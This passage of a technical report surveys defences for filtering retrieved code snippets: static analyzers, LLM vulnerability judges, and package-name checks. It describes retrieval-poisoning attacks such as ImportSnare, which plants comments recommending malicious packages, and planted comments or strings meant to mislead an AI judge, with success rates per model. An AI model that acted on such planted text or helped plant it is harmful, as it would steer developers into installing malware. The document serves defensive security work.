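### What analyzers catch and what they wrongly flag

The closest evidence on snippets comes from code that language models generated and from small programs that researchers wrote as tests. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human judgments of 1,080 samples. GPT-4o wrote ten samples for each of 108 tasks, most likely all in Python. Each task tended to provoke one weakness, and reviewers found that weakness in 39% of the samples.

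In *CASTLE*, Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues (2025) tested analyzers on 250 C programs averaging 42 lines. Experts wrote six vulnerable and four clean programs by hand for each of 25 weaknesses. All the programs compile, which makes the test easier for the tools than real snippets would be.

Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working Python programs that three models wrote for three benchmarks. SecEvalPlus checks security with tests, BaxBench by attacking a running web application, and RiskyPy with a language model as judge. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which an analyzer had flagged a model's solution.

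| Code tested | Analyzer | Vulnerable samples flagged (recall) | Safe samples flagged (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 generated samples | CodeQL | 34% | 11% |
| 1,080 generated samples | Semgrep | 54% | 31% |
| 1,080 generated samples | CodeQL and Semgrep agree | 30% | 6% |
| 250 small C programs | CodeQL | 29% | 21% |
| 250 small C programs | Semgrep Code | 23% | 27% |
| 250 small C programs | GCC's analyzer | 27% | 24% |
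| 250 small C programs | Cppcheck | 13% | 0% |
| 250 small C programs | Clang Analyzer | 9% | 1% |
| SecEvalPlus | Semgrep or Bandit | 4–6% | 2–8% |
| BaxBench | Semgrep or Bandit | 32–42% | 31–36% |
| RiskyPy | Semgrep or Bandit | 80–94% | 70–86% |

The false positive rates for the generated samples and the three Python benchmarks are calculated from the published shares and precision. The BaxBench row leaves out one model that produced only 12 working applications.

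The last three rows show how much recall depends on the test set. The same two analyzers flagged about 5% of the insecure programs in one benchmark and more than 80% in another. Many weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern that a rule could match. RiskyPy consists of tasks that set off the rules, and the analyzers flagged most of its safe programs too. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 47.6% of the flagged RiskyPy programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all its working programs, so a flag barely raised the probability that a program was insecure.

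Some of these "false" alarms are debatable. When two experienced engineers independently labelled 50 of the RiskyPy programs, they agreed on only 33, mainly because one was stricter. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed much more often, but they looked only for the weakness each task targeted. A sample that counts as safe may therefore contain another flaw that the analyzer was right to report.

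Firouzi and Ghafari also show that similar totals can hide disagreement about individual samples. Semgrep matched the human reviewers on only 65% of samples, even though it classified 60% as secure and they classified 61% as secure. The tools missed several flaws, including a web redirect with a regular expression that was meant to allow only addresses at example.com but could be bypassed with an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com`. The code contains a check in the right place, and most rules can't detect whether that check works.

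An off-the-shelf rule set will probably catch between a tenth and a half of ordinary flawed snippets, and it may wrongly reject up to about a third of the good ones. The tools with the fewest false alarms, Cppcheck and the Clang Analyzer, also catch the least. Results on complete projects suggest that more context doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025), CodeQL's average recall on whole projects was 28%, about the same as on the small C programs. In *Memoir*, 95.66% of 865 CodeQL alerts from 120 Java projects were false, partly because real projects consist mostly of safe code.

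Running several analyzers helps only if their rules differ. Requiring CodeQL and Semgrep to agree cut the false positive rate to about 6% but missed 70% of the vulnerable samples. Agreement between Bandit and Semgrep adds little because, according to Lunghi and colleagues, the two tools share rules for the most common patterns in the benchmarks, including `eval`, `pickle` and shell commands.

### Scans of Stack Overflow

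Scans of Stack Overflow, the programming forum, cover the kind of snippet a knowledge base might hold. They mostly count alerts without establishing how many are correct, but the counts indicate how much a filter would remove. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) summarizes several of these scans. One searched for six insecure practices and flagged 3,685 of 529,054 Python code blocks, or 0.7%. Another used a trained classifier, which marked 30% of 3,834 snippets as insecure. The second study looked at cryptography misuse in Java, where mistakes are easy to make, so the gap doesn't mean either method was wrong. A filter with a few specific rules would remove very little from a general Python collection, though the collection's encryption examples might need a much closer look.

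The results also change as people edit their answers. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six earlier studies on newer data and got significantly different results for four. One of the four had scanned C and C++ snippets with Cppcheck. In the newer data, a larger share of the snippets was vulnerable, and the mix of weaknesses had changed. Individual snippets can improve, however. One answer from January 2013 contained three weaknesses, and by July 2020 someone had fixed two. A knowledge base that saved the answer before those fixes would still offer the old version, so it makes sense to download forum code again before rescanning it.

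### Discarding false alarms with a language model

A language model can check each alert against the code and classify it as real or false. Wang and colleagues tested this on 89 CodeQL alerts that people had reviewed, of which 44.9% were real. Using only the votes of three models removed 59.2% of the false alarms but also lost 15% of the real alerts. When another model made the decision from the three models' arguments, it removed 77.6% of the false alarms and kept 98% of the real alerts. The paper reports a resulting precision of 81.7%, although its other figures imply about 78%.

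The 98% is a share of the real alerts, not of all flaws. The models check only code that the analyzer flagged, so this step can't raise recall. If the same rates held for Semgrep on Firouzi and Ghafari's samples, the false positive rate would fall from 31% to about 7%, and recall from 54% to 53%. This is a rough estimate, because it applies results for CodeQL to another analyzer and different code.

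*QASecClaw* (2026) reports a similar gain on the OWASP benchmark, a standard set of test cases for security tools. A model that reviewed Semgrep's findings cut false alarms from 560 to 64 and reduced recall by 3.1%. But success on this benchmark may not carry over to real code. In *ZeroFalse* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged CodeQL alerts with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.91 on the OWASP Java benchmark but only 0.37 on seven open-source projects. Newer models may do better, but a team should test them on alerts from its own code before using them to dismiss the analyzer's alerts.

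Correcting the rule is sometimes better than judging its alerts one by one. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) studied why CodeQL raised false alarms in Java projects and rewrote the queries to account for the causes. The new queries removed 409 of 500 false positives and kept 7 of 8 true positives. Eight true positives are too few to show how many real flaws such changes would lose. Still, a corrected query suits a filter because anyone can inspect it, it adds no model call, and it prevents the same false alarm next time. In the log-download example, this would mean updating the query once to account for `securityCheck`.

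False comments can also mislead a model that judges alerts. Gadey and colleagues planted functions that include claims such as "All file paths are validated and normalized". The model should therefore see the code with its comments blanked out, and it shouldn't be able to dismiss alerts from rules that always block.

### Choosing which rules block a snippet

Default rule sets are meant to give developers a list of things to review, so a filter that blocked on every alert would lose far too many good examples. A good way to choose which rules should block is to run each one on pairs of vulnerable and repaired versions of the same function. A rule that flags both versions doesn't separate good examples from bad ones and shouldn't block. If a rule flags only the vulnerable version, the next step is to run it on the knowledge base and review a sample of perhaps 50 alerts to see how many are real.

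Pattern rules are best suited to blocking code that is dangerous almost anywhere it appears and has a safe alternative. Examples include `gets`, `yaml.load()` without a safe loader, and `sprintf` with text of unknown length. Many of these flaws need only a small local repair, so a reviewer can often fix the snippet instead of dropping it. Pattern rules also suit the filter's own list of operations to always block.

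Taint alerts can justify blocking a snippet for SQL injection (CWE-89), command injection (CWE-78) or path traversal (CWE-22) when the snippet contains the whole path from source to sink and every function on that path is known. All ten types of weakness that Gadey and colleagues planted run from a source to a sink, although an analyzer can't always identify the source from the function alone. For cross-site scripting (CWE-79), it is better to log alerts than to block snippets until the analyzer accounts for how the project's framework escapes output.

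Other rules should log a finding without blocking the snippet. *Does Collaborative Editing Help Mitigate Security Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Shared IoT Code Examples?* (2022) found 740 vulnerable snippets on three question-and-answer sites, and 520 of them contained CWE-398, a general category for poor code quality. Blocking on CWE-398 would remove many untidy snippets but few dangerous ones. Most projects should also only log memory leaks and unclosed files, though a server that must run for months should perhaps block them.

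Some rules flag code that the task requires. In BaxBench, the most frequent alert concerned servers that listen on 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from any network. Applications in containers often need this setting, and the benchmark's specification required it. A filter that blocked on the rule would reject correct server examples. Automatic repair would be no better. When Lunghi and colleagues passed the alert to the models, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction to put the task first.

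Static analyzers have no usable rule for many weaknesses. *Security of LLM-generated Code* found that CodeQL covered only some of the weaknesses on the standard list of the 25 most dangerous. According to *DeVAIC*, CodeQL's Python queries covered 44 CWE types in 2024, whereas the Python functions in Lin and colleagues' dataset contain 110. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough because CWE types overlap.

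Missing authorization is the most important example. A function might delete an invoice by its number for any logged-in user, without checking that the invoice belongs to that user. Every line is correct and no dangerous function appears. Whether the missing check is necessary depends on the application's policy, which isn't in the snippet. The same is true of errors in business logic, such as a refund that a customer can claim twice.

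A team can close part of this gap with rules for its own code. If every request handler in a project must call `requireRole`, a short Semgrep rule can flag the handlers that don't. Dubniczky and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which standard analyzers detected between 11.2% and 26.5% of the flaws, and additional Semgrep rules raised the figure to 44.7%. But such a rule works only where the convention applies. A snippet from another project may check permissions under another name or in another file, so for outside code the rule should only log matches for a reviewer to judge.

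## Using trained and LLM-based vulnerability detectors

A vulnerability detector predicts whether code is vulnerable without needing a written rule for each flaw, so it may detect the missing check in the invoice example. It is either a classifier trained on labelled examples or a general language model with a suitable prompt, which researchers often call a judge. Detectors can process code that analyzers can't and use clues that rules don't cover, but they often give the same answer for a vulnerable function and its repaired version.

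### How a detector reaches a verdict

A trained classifier usually starts as a small language model for code, such as CodeBERT, CodeT5 or UniXcoder, which researchers train further on functions labelled vulnerable or safe. The model turns a function into a vector, and a final layer turns the vector into a score. The filter flags every snippet whose score is above a threshold, which a team can lower to catch more flaws or raise to lose fewer safe ones. A classifier doesn't follow instructions, including a comment such as "mark this code as safe", but the comment does change the vector and may change the score.

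What the classifier learns depends on its training examples. PrimeVul, a common source of these, contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions, according to *AEGIS* (2026). When the vulnerable and safe functions are unrelated, a classifier can do fairly well by learning what vulnerable code tends to look like, without learning what makes it vulnerable. *PatchCon* (2026) tries to prevent this with a training method that pushes the vectors of vulnerable and safe functions apart and gives extra weight to pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The two versions share most of their text, so the classifier has to learn from the few lines that differ.

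Even such pairs contain a shortcut, because most repairs add a check, which makes the function longer. In 87.5% of the 1,000 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) used for *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, the repaired function was longer. A classifier that had learned only to flag the shorter function would score well on these pairs, but an attacker could fool it by adding a few useless lines.

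A prompted language model reads instructions and the code, then writes an analysis and a verdict. It needs no training examples, it can explain its answer, and a team can change what it looks for by editing the prompt. But it is slower, may give a different answer when run again on the same code, and processes an attacker's text in the code the same way as its instructions.

Neither type of detector needs code that compiles, so both can scan a documentation example with `>>>` prompts or a Java function without its imports. *SecCodePRM* (2026) even tests models on unfinished code, where the task is to decide whether the current piece is vulnerable given the code before it.

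A language model can also make a rough judgment about intent. In the C logging example, it will probably infer from the parameter name `user_input` that the text comes from a user. It may also notice that a function for deleting records should check who is asking, or that a date-formatting helper has no reason to download a script.

However, a model that accepts incomplete code may still lack the information it needs. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. When a packet is empty, one function sets a pointer to null and reports success. A function in another file then uses the pointer without checking it. The packet function alone doesn't show whether the program is vulnerable, because its callers might check the pointer. A language model will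 still label the code vulnerable or safe, whereas an analyzer that can't follow the call will often report nothing.

Adding the functions that the code calls to the prompt doesn't reliably help. In Lira and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 Mini recognized 74% of vulnerable functions when shown them alone, but only 54% when the prompt also included the functions they called. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized 98 to 99% either way.

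### A judge that knew what to look for

The poisoning results of Lin and colleagues depend on a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V2.5, which worked in two steps. It first used the patch and public description of a known vulnerability to summarize the mistake and its repair. For example, the patch for CVE-2022-1733 made the program check for the end of a string before looking for a backslash. The summary described the mistake as accessing a string beyond its end without proper checks, and the repair as confirming that the access is within bounds. The judge then received such summaries together with the code and marked each one "found" or "not found". Code counted as vulnerable if at least one was marked "found". Including the repair was meant to reduce false alarms, because the judge could check whether the code already dealt with the problem.

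Lin and colleagues also ran the judge on the vulnerable and repaired versions of every function in their dataset. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, which is possible because exactly half of these versions were vulnerable.

| Language | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| C++ | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
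| Java | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Python | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

This recall is well above the analyzers' recall on generated code and small C programs, and the judge raised a moderate number of false alarms. But the judge had a large advantage because, as Lin and colleagues describe the procedure, the patterns for each function included the one from its own patch. The judge therefore only had to check for a mistake already described in its input. A filter has no patch for an unfamiliar snippet, so it may do much worse.

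A more realistic method is to look up similar past mistakes. *VulInstruct* (2025) retrieves security requirements from earlier patches and vulnerability reports and gives them to the model. The benefit depends on whether those patches and reports cover the relevant mistake.

The judge's errors also affect the poisoning results. It would have flagged roughly 14% of GPT-4o's outputs even if all of them had been safe. Correcting for its error rates on the pairs would lower the vulnerable share of GPT-4o's code from 26% to about 20% with nothing planted, and raise it from 42% to about 46% with one planted function. These estimates are rough because the judge's error rates may differ on generated code. They suggest that the published figures overstate how often the model writes vulnerable code when nothing is planted and may understate the effect of poisoning.

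### Telling a vulnerable function from its repaired version

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested current models without giving them any patterns. They used pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, with exact duplicates removed. They asked each model three times whether each function contained "a memory-safety or security vulnerability" and took the majority answer. A pair counted as correct only if the model flagged the vulnerable function and cleared the repaired one, and as reversed if it got both wrong. Recall and the false positive rate in the table are calculated from the other columns.

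| Model | Correct pairs | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 71% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 67% | 10% | 5% | 84% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 93% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10% | 41% | 45% | 3% | 51% | 45% |
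| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 67% | 19% | 6% | 76% | 73% |

GPT-5.2 caught 93% of the vulnerable functions, but it also flagged 84% of the repaired ones. In most pairs, each model gave both versions the same answer, so the verdict depended mainly on the code the two versions shared. This matters for a filter because Gadey and colleagues' attacker inserts a flaw into a repaired function. A filter that used GPT-5.2 with this prompt might stop most such snippets, but it would also reject most of the good examples they resemble.

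The share of correct pairs can mislead on its own. A coin toss would get 25% right, the same share as Grok 4.3, but would also reverse 25%. A better measure is the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs, which equals recall minus the false positive rate. It is zero for a coin toss, 22 percentage points for Grok 4.3 and 3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The same calculation gives 57 to 64 points for Lin and colleagues' judge, an older model from the same company as DeepSeek-V3.2. The functions and prompts differed, but the patterns probably explain most of this gap. A judge seems to do far better when checking for a specific mistake than when deciding whether anything is wrong.

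Results on five published sets of pairs were similar, with 6 to 24% correct. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 smaller open models on the 1,000 pairs. For 37 of them, the difference between correct and reversed pairs was too small to distinguish from zero. Training for security work didn't help, as seven models trained for it scored between -3 and 4 points.

The models' internal activations contained more information than their answers. A simple classifier trained on those activations ranked the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 78% of pairs where the two were similar in length. That rate fell to about 55% when the repair had removed code, which suggests that the classifier mostly recognized added checks. The classifier was also tested with both versions available to compare, while a filter usually has only one.

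The test probably understates how well detectors would perform in a filter. Some of the flaws depend on code outside the function, and Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on the same pairs. The test covers only C and C++, whereas many injection flaws in web code are visible within one function. Repaired functions are also unusually hard to recognize as safe, because they contain the same risky operations as the vulnerable versions.

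False alarms may be rarer on ordinary code. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on C, Java and Python functions and found false positive rates of 10 to 50%. A model specialized for security had the lowest rate, 9.7%, and a precision of 0.904. They present this as evidence for specialized models, but a detector that flags little code can achieve both figures while missing many flaws. Such a detector could also do well on ordinary functions and still fail to separate the two versions in a pair.

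Other high scores should be read with similar care. Lira and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged 98 to 99% of vulnerable functions when shown each function in isolation. The functions came from ReposVul, the dataset behind Lin and colleagues' study. The test included no safe functions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. *TREAT* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.69 for GPT-5 on single functions from PrimeVul. Flagging everything gives an F1 score of 0.67 on a test set where half the functions are vulnerable.

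Older results on PrimeVul's pairs were also poor. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite 2024 results of 13% correct for GPT-4 and 2 to 3% for classifiers with 7 billion parameters, which judged both functions safe in most pairs. The seven models in the table scored 7 to 18% on the same benchmark. Wang and Huang's *Security Is Relative* (2026) reports a much higher score of 64%, using several agents that first write down what the code must guarantee and then check whether it does. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) has agents debate the verdict using different kinds of reasoning and reports better results than two earlier multi-agent methods.

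None of these pair results covers Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, two of the models in Sun and colleagues' study of coding agents. That study's figure for how often the agents recognized their own flaws measures recall. Without a false positive rate, it doesn't show whether the agents can distinguish flawed code from the repaired version.

### When two judges disagree

Gadey and colleagues had two judges apply the same rules to the same outputs from Qwen 3.5 9B. Without a defence, GLM-5.1 found the planted weakness in 80% of the 85 outputs, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B found it in all of them. With CodeGuarder's security advice in the prompt, the figures were 40% and 61.2% respectively. Their verdicts therefore differed on at least 17 outputs without the defence and at least 18 with it.

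CodeGuarder helps but doesn't stop the attack, whose success fell by half according to GLM-5.1 and by 39% according to DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Gadey and colleagues chose GLM-5.1 as the main judge because it is larger and more conservative, but they report no human labels that would show which judge was right. Cichoń and Dmitruk's test provides some evidence against DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Its 16-billion-parameter version, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, flagged 66% of all functions and separated vulnerable from repaired ones no better than chance.

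An attack success rate or filter benefit measured by a single judge could therefore be off by 20 percentage points. Comparing two filters with the same judge is safer than trusting either number, provided the judge can tell vulnerable code from safe code. A team can test this on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code from its own security fixes. If the judge flags 70% of the vulnerable versions and 65% of the repaired ones, it is mostly responding to the kind of code rather than the vulnerability. With about 200 pairs, the measured share of correct pairs is accurate to within about 5 points.

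If a second judge from another company disagrees with the first, a person can review the case. But both judges can agree and still be wrong. For example, both may flag any function that opens a file as vulnerable.

LLM judges can be more reliable on easier tasks. In *DREA* (2026), a language model rated the quality of another system's reasoning about vulnerabilities and agreed with two security researchers on 96% and 94% of cases. These figures don't measure how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar code.

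### Asking for a named weakness and a path

Gadey and colleagues' judge prompt is a good starting point for a filter. It names one CWE and describes the dangerous pattern, such as opening a file from user input without resolving the path and checking that it stays in the allowed folder. It also includes a warning that the named CWE is there to focus the review and isn't the answer. The judge may call the code vulnerable only if it can identify the whole taint path.

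For the log-download function with `trim()`, a good answer would list these parts:

- **Source:** the `filename` parameter, which `@RequestParam` marks as part of a web request.
- **Passthrough:** `filename.trim()`, followed by joining the name to the folder's path.
- **Sink:** `new FileInputStream(fullPath)`.

Software can then verify that each quoted piece of code appears in the snippet and that the sink is on the list for path traversal. This catches invented evidence but not a wrong judgment about whether a check in the code works. The prompt therefore gives examples of useless checks, including an `isValidUrl` function that always returns true. It also names safe alternatives, such as reading data into one specific type instead of accepting any object.

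Evidence matters because, as *VulInstruct* points out, a model can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. A convincing explanation isn't enough either. Lira and colleagues reviewed a sample of explanations by hand and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had correctly identified and explained the vulnerability in 93.6% of cases. But all of those functions were vulnerable, so the result doesn't measure how often the model would write an equally convincing explanation for safe code.

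The filter should check only for weaknesses that the snippet could plausibly contain. For example, it should check for path traversal if the code opens files, and for SQL injection if the code builds a database query. Checking every snippet for every weakness increases false alarms. If each check had a false positive rate of 15% and the errors were independent, four checks would flag nearly half of all safe snippets.

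One part of the prompt should change for use in a filter. Gadey and colleagues told the judge to answer "safe" if any link in the path was missing or vague. This avoids exaggerating an attack's success when measuring it, but in a filter it would let an attacker hide the missing link in a function that the snippet doesn't include. The judge should have a third answer, "can't tell", and name the function it needs to see. The system can then fetch that function from the knowledge base or treat the snippet as unchecked.

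Code should also count as unchecked when the detector's verdict is missing. When Cichoń and Dmitruk limited answers to 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 reached the limit before giving a verdict in 19.3% of cases. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced this to 0.6%. Another model put its verdict in bold type, and the parser missed it for 14.1% of functions. Using a second language model to read the answers does not solve this, since Grok 4.3 returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty answers it received.

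### Keeping planted text away from the judge

The judge should see the code with its comments blanked out, because false safety claims in the comments can mislead it. Such claims make little difference to the model that writes the code. Gadey and colleagues' attack on CodeLlama succeeded in 79 of 85 cases with the claims and in 77 without them.

Removing comments doesn't remove all the attacker's text. A string can contain an instruction to the judge, and a function name can suggest that a path is already safe. The filter can replace long passages of ordinary prose in strings with a placeholder, but it should keep SQL and shell commands because the judge needs them to recognize injection flaws. Renaming functions would remove misleading names, but also useful clues about what the code does. It is better to tell the judge that a name is never evidence of safety and require it to cite the code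 that makes the value safe.

The system should also mark the start and end of the snippet with a random marker that the attacker can't predict, and tell the judge to treat everything inside as material to examine. The judge should have no tools and no memory of earlier snippets, so that a successful instruction can change only one verdict. For valuable or suspicious snippets, the filter can run the judge on both the original and the cleaned copy. If the original passes and the cleaned copy doesn't, the text probably influenced the verdict, which is a reason to hold the snippet for review.

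These precautions follow from how such models work, but none of the studies above measured how often instructions planted in a snippet change a judge's verdict.

### Combining the verdict with an analyzer's

Simply counting detectors' votes works poorly because the filter must either miss most flaws or lose most good examples. Suppose a filter combines Semgrep, which had 54% recall and a 31% false positive rate on generated code, with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 71% and 55% on function pairs. If their errors were independent, blocking only the snippets that both flagged would catch 38% of the vulnerable snippets and reject 17% of the safe ones. Blocking every snippet that either flagged would catch 87% and reject 69%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the two sets of results come from different code and the errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

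It makes more sense to use each tool for what it does well. When a taint rule raises an alert, the analyzer has already found a source and a sink, so the judge only has to decide whether the code between them makes the data safe. Judges seem to do best on specific questions like this. Wang and colleagues tested language models on a similar task, reviewing CodeQL's alerts, and got good results.

The judge can also suggest additions to the analyzer's list of sanitizers. When an entry such as the log-download function is added to the knowledge base, the judge can read the body of `securityCheck` and propose it as a sanitizer. Once a person confirms the suggestion, the taint rule can handle every later snippet that calls `securityCheck` without another model call.

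The judge may be the only automatic check for missing authorization and other weaknesses that no rule covers. Because false positive rates were so high in the pair tests, the system shouldn't remove a snippet on the judge's verdict alone. It can instead queue a flagged snippet for a reviewer at ingestion, and at query time it can prefer a snippet that fits the request equally well and wasn't flagged.

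## Checking package names in retrieved code

A vulnerability detector can check the code in a snippet, but not the code in the packages the snippet imports. To check those packages, a filter needs outside information about which package each name refers to, who published it and when. The filter extracts every package name and download address from the snippet, looks up the names in the registry, and determines whether the model should see them.

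### Finding every name and download address

Most package names appear in import statements and install commands. A parser can list a Python snippet's imports and drop modules that come with the language, such as `json`. Install commands take many forms, including `pip install`, `npm install` and lines in a requirements file, so each form needs its own pattern.

Extracting package names carelessly causes many false alarms. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a checker for code written by small open models. Their first version searched the model's whole answer and mistook ordinary words such as "github" for packages. It flagged so many names that the system gave up on 79% of requests. Parsing the code and ignoring text outside code blocks lowered this to 57%, and recognizing import names that differ from package names lowered it to 30%. The three versions ran on overlapping but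 different sets of 58 to 70 requests, so each gain is approximate.

However, a filter for retrieved text also needs to check some of the text outside the code. *ImportSnare* adds its recommendation as a comment below the import of the genuine package, so a parser that reads only imports would miss the planted name. One solution is to compare the words in comments and surrounding text with the packages that the snippet imports. Of the 21 planted names in *ImportSnare*'s main test, 17 contain the full name of the package they were meant to replace, such as `matplotlib_safe`. Genuine add-ons such as `pytest-cov` also match this pattern, so the filter should send a matching name to the registry check rather than reject it.

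The filter should also record where each package would come from. Commands that download and run a script belong on the list of operations to always block. The option `--extra-index-url` is a less obvious risk because it makes pip, Python's package installer, search an additional registry. If both registries offer a package, pip installs the higher version. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) includes a scenario in which a README directs the developer to a second registry for one private package. That registry also offers an attacker's copy of `pytest`, a common testing tool, labeled version 99.0.0, so pip installs that copy too.

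Coding agents often miss such redirections. When Bagmar and Saraf hid one in a requirements file, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught it in all ten runs, but the other eight combinations of model and tool caught it in only 15 of 80 runs. A rule that rejects any registry not on a list of accepted addresses would catch it every time. The list is necessary because the option also has ordinary uses. For example, one of PyTorch's own registry addresses appears in more than 10,000 requirements files on GitHub.

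### From import names to package names

Programs load the image library OpenCV with `import cv2`, but the package to install is `opencv-python`. Likewise, `PIL` comes from the package Pillow. A filter that looks up import names as if they were package names will therefore raise false alarms. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that 10 to 14% of the apparently invented package mentions in an earlier version of the study were correct import names of real packages. The corrected study uses a published map of about 1,157 import names, whereas Raj and Sahu's map has 24 entries.

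The map can also help an attacker. Suppose someone registers a malicious package called `cv2` and plants a snippet containing `pip install cv2`. A filter that translated the name would approve `opencv-python`, but the developer would install the malicious package. Raj and Sahu prevent this by using the map only when the registry has no package under the original name.

Their rule probably rejects a lot of correct code, though. They report that half of the names their checker flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. But 54 of those 90 flags were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are import names of genuine packages. The code was correct wherever these names came from import statements.

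Churilov's rule suits a filter better. It translates names found only in import statements and checks names in install commands exactly as written. The filter can also attach the correct package name to the snippet, so neither the model nor the developer has to guess it.

### What a registry lookup can show

The simplest lookup checks whether the package exists. If it doesn't, the name may be private, misspelled or invented, or an attacker may be planning to register it. *ImportSnare* points out that an attacker can plant the documentation first and publish the package once models start recommending it. The scanner should therefore flag a missing name at ingestion, even though nobody can install the package yet. Of 2,282 missing names that Churilov tracked, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

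Finding a package in the registry is little evidence that it is safe, because an attacker can publish it before the check. According to Churilov, anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads. Some names also still resolve after the original package is gone, because npm replaces malicious packages with harmless placeholders. If the registry doesn't respond, the filter should treat the name as unchecked.

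The remaining checks use the package's history. The registry gives the date of each upload, so age is the easiest to obtain. A high download count isn't strong evidence of safety. The package `sklearn` is a deprecated stand-in for `scikit-learn`, yet Bagmar and Saraf report about 1.8 million downloads of it in a month.

Maintainer information is harder to use. Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features, but about four fifths of its signal came from the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link. A rule that flagged only packages with no listed maintainer and no GitHub link did as well, although each test set contained only 2 to 12 invented names. PyPI's public interface hides maintainers from outsiders, so legitimate small projects can appear to have none, and an attacker can easily add a GitHub link. A recent change of owner is probably a better warning sign, but the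 filter can detect one only if it keeps earlier records.

A scanner should compare names with popular packages, not with the whole registry. npm has about 4.2 million names and PyPI 857,000, so almost any short name is close to another. When Churilov allowed two single-letter edits, 81 of 104 invented names matched an existing package. The scanner should also count two swapped letters as one edit, because otherwise a limit of one edit would miss `tdqm`, a misspelling of the progress-bar package `tqdm` that Bagmar and Saraf found in more than 960 requirements files.

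Finally, the filter should look for malware reports in a database such as OSV, which lists known vulnerabilities and malicious packages. It should keep old reports even after the registry removes the package. Churilov found that current models suggested the names of at least 23 packages that had previously contained malware.

### One package, from import to verdict

Suppose the retriever returns a documentation example that groups similar images and imports `json`, `cv2` and `pyzenith`. The filter drops `json` and maps `cv2` to `opencv-python`, a long-established package. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) uses `pyzenith` as its main example, with registry data from May 23, 2026.

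| Check on `pyzenith` | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | On PyPI | Passes a check for existence |
| Age | Registered 156 days earlier | Recent, because the limit is 180 days |
| Releases | 18 | The rule for new packages with one release doesn't apply |
| Author | Field is empty | The rule for new packages with no author applies |
| Malware reports | None in OSV | No alarm |
| Summary | A framework for optimizing machine-learning models | No automatic alarm, but no mention of grouping images |

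The rule for new packages without an author gives `pyzenith` a suspicion score of 0.30. The researchers chose this score by judgment and treat it as if they had reviewed ten such packages and found three bad. If a reviewer finds the next such package legitimate, the rule's score falls to 3 out of 11, or 0.27.

A filter that blocks at 0.5 would let the package through. It would be better to send it to a reviewer and use another suitable snippet in the meantime. If the developer had asked for `pyzenith` by name, it would make more sense to show the registry facts and let the developer decide. Hillah and colleagues stress that they don't accuse the package of anything and that it may be a legitimate young project. Without further evidence, their rule would stop flagging it in mid-June, when it turned 180 days old, even if nobody had examined it.

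### How well planted documentation works

The attack in *ImportSnare* adds two pieces of text to genuine documentation. The first is a string of up to 20 meaningless tokens that makes the document rank higher. An automated search chooses the string using 80% of a set of programming questions, and the other 20% serve as test requests. The second is the comment that recommends the attacker's package, usually as safer or more stable. The attack translates several such comments into eight languages and uses the one most likely to make a small local model write the planted name.

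The target model received ten retrieved documents with each request. The attack counted as successful only if the planted name appeared in an import statement.

| Planted name | Language | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `matplotlib_safe` | Python | 0.032 | 0.677 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.258 |
| `pandas_v2` | Python | 0.023 | 0.360 | 0.384 | 0.198 | 0.233 |
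| `malware_seaborn` | Python | 0.200 | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| `sckit-learn` | Python | 0.129 | 0.452 | 0.387 | 0.065 | 0.000 |
| `requstss` | Python | 0.000 | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
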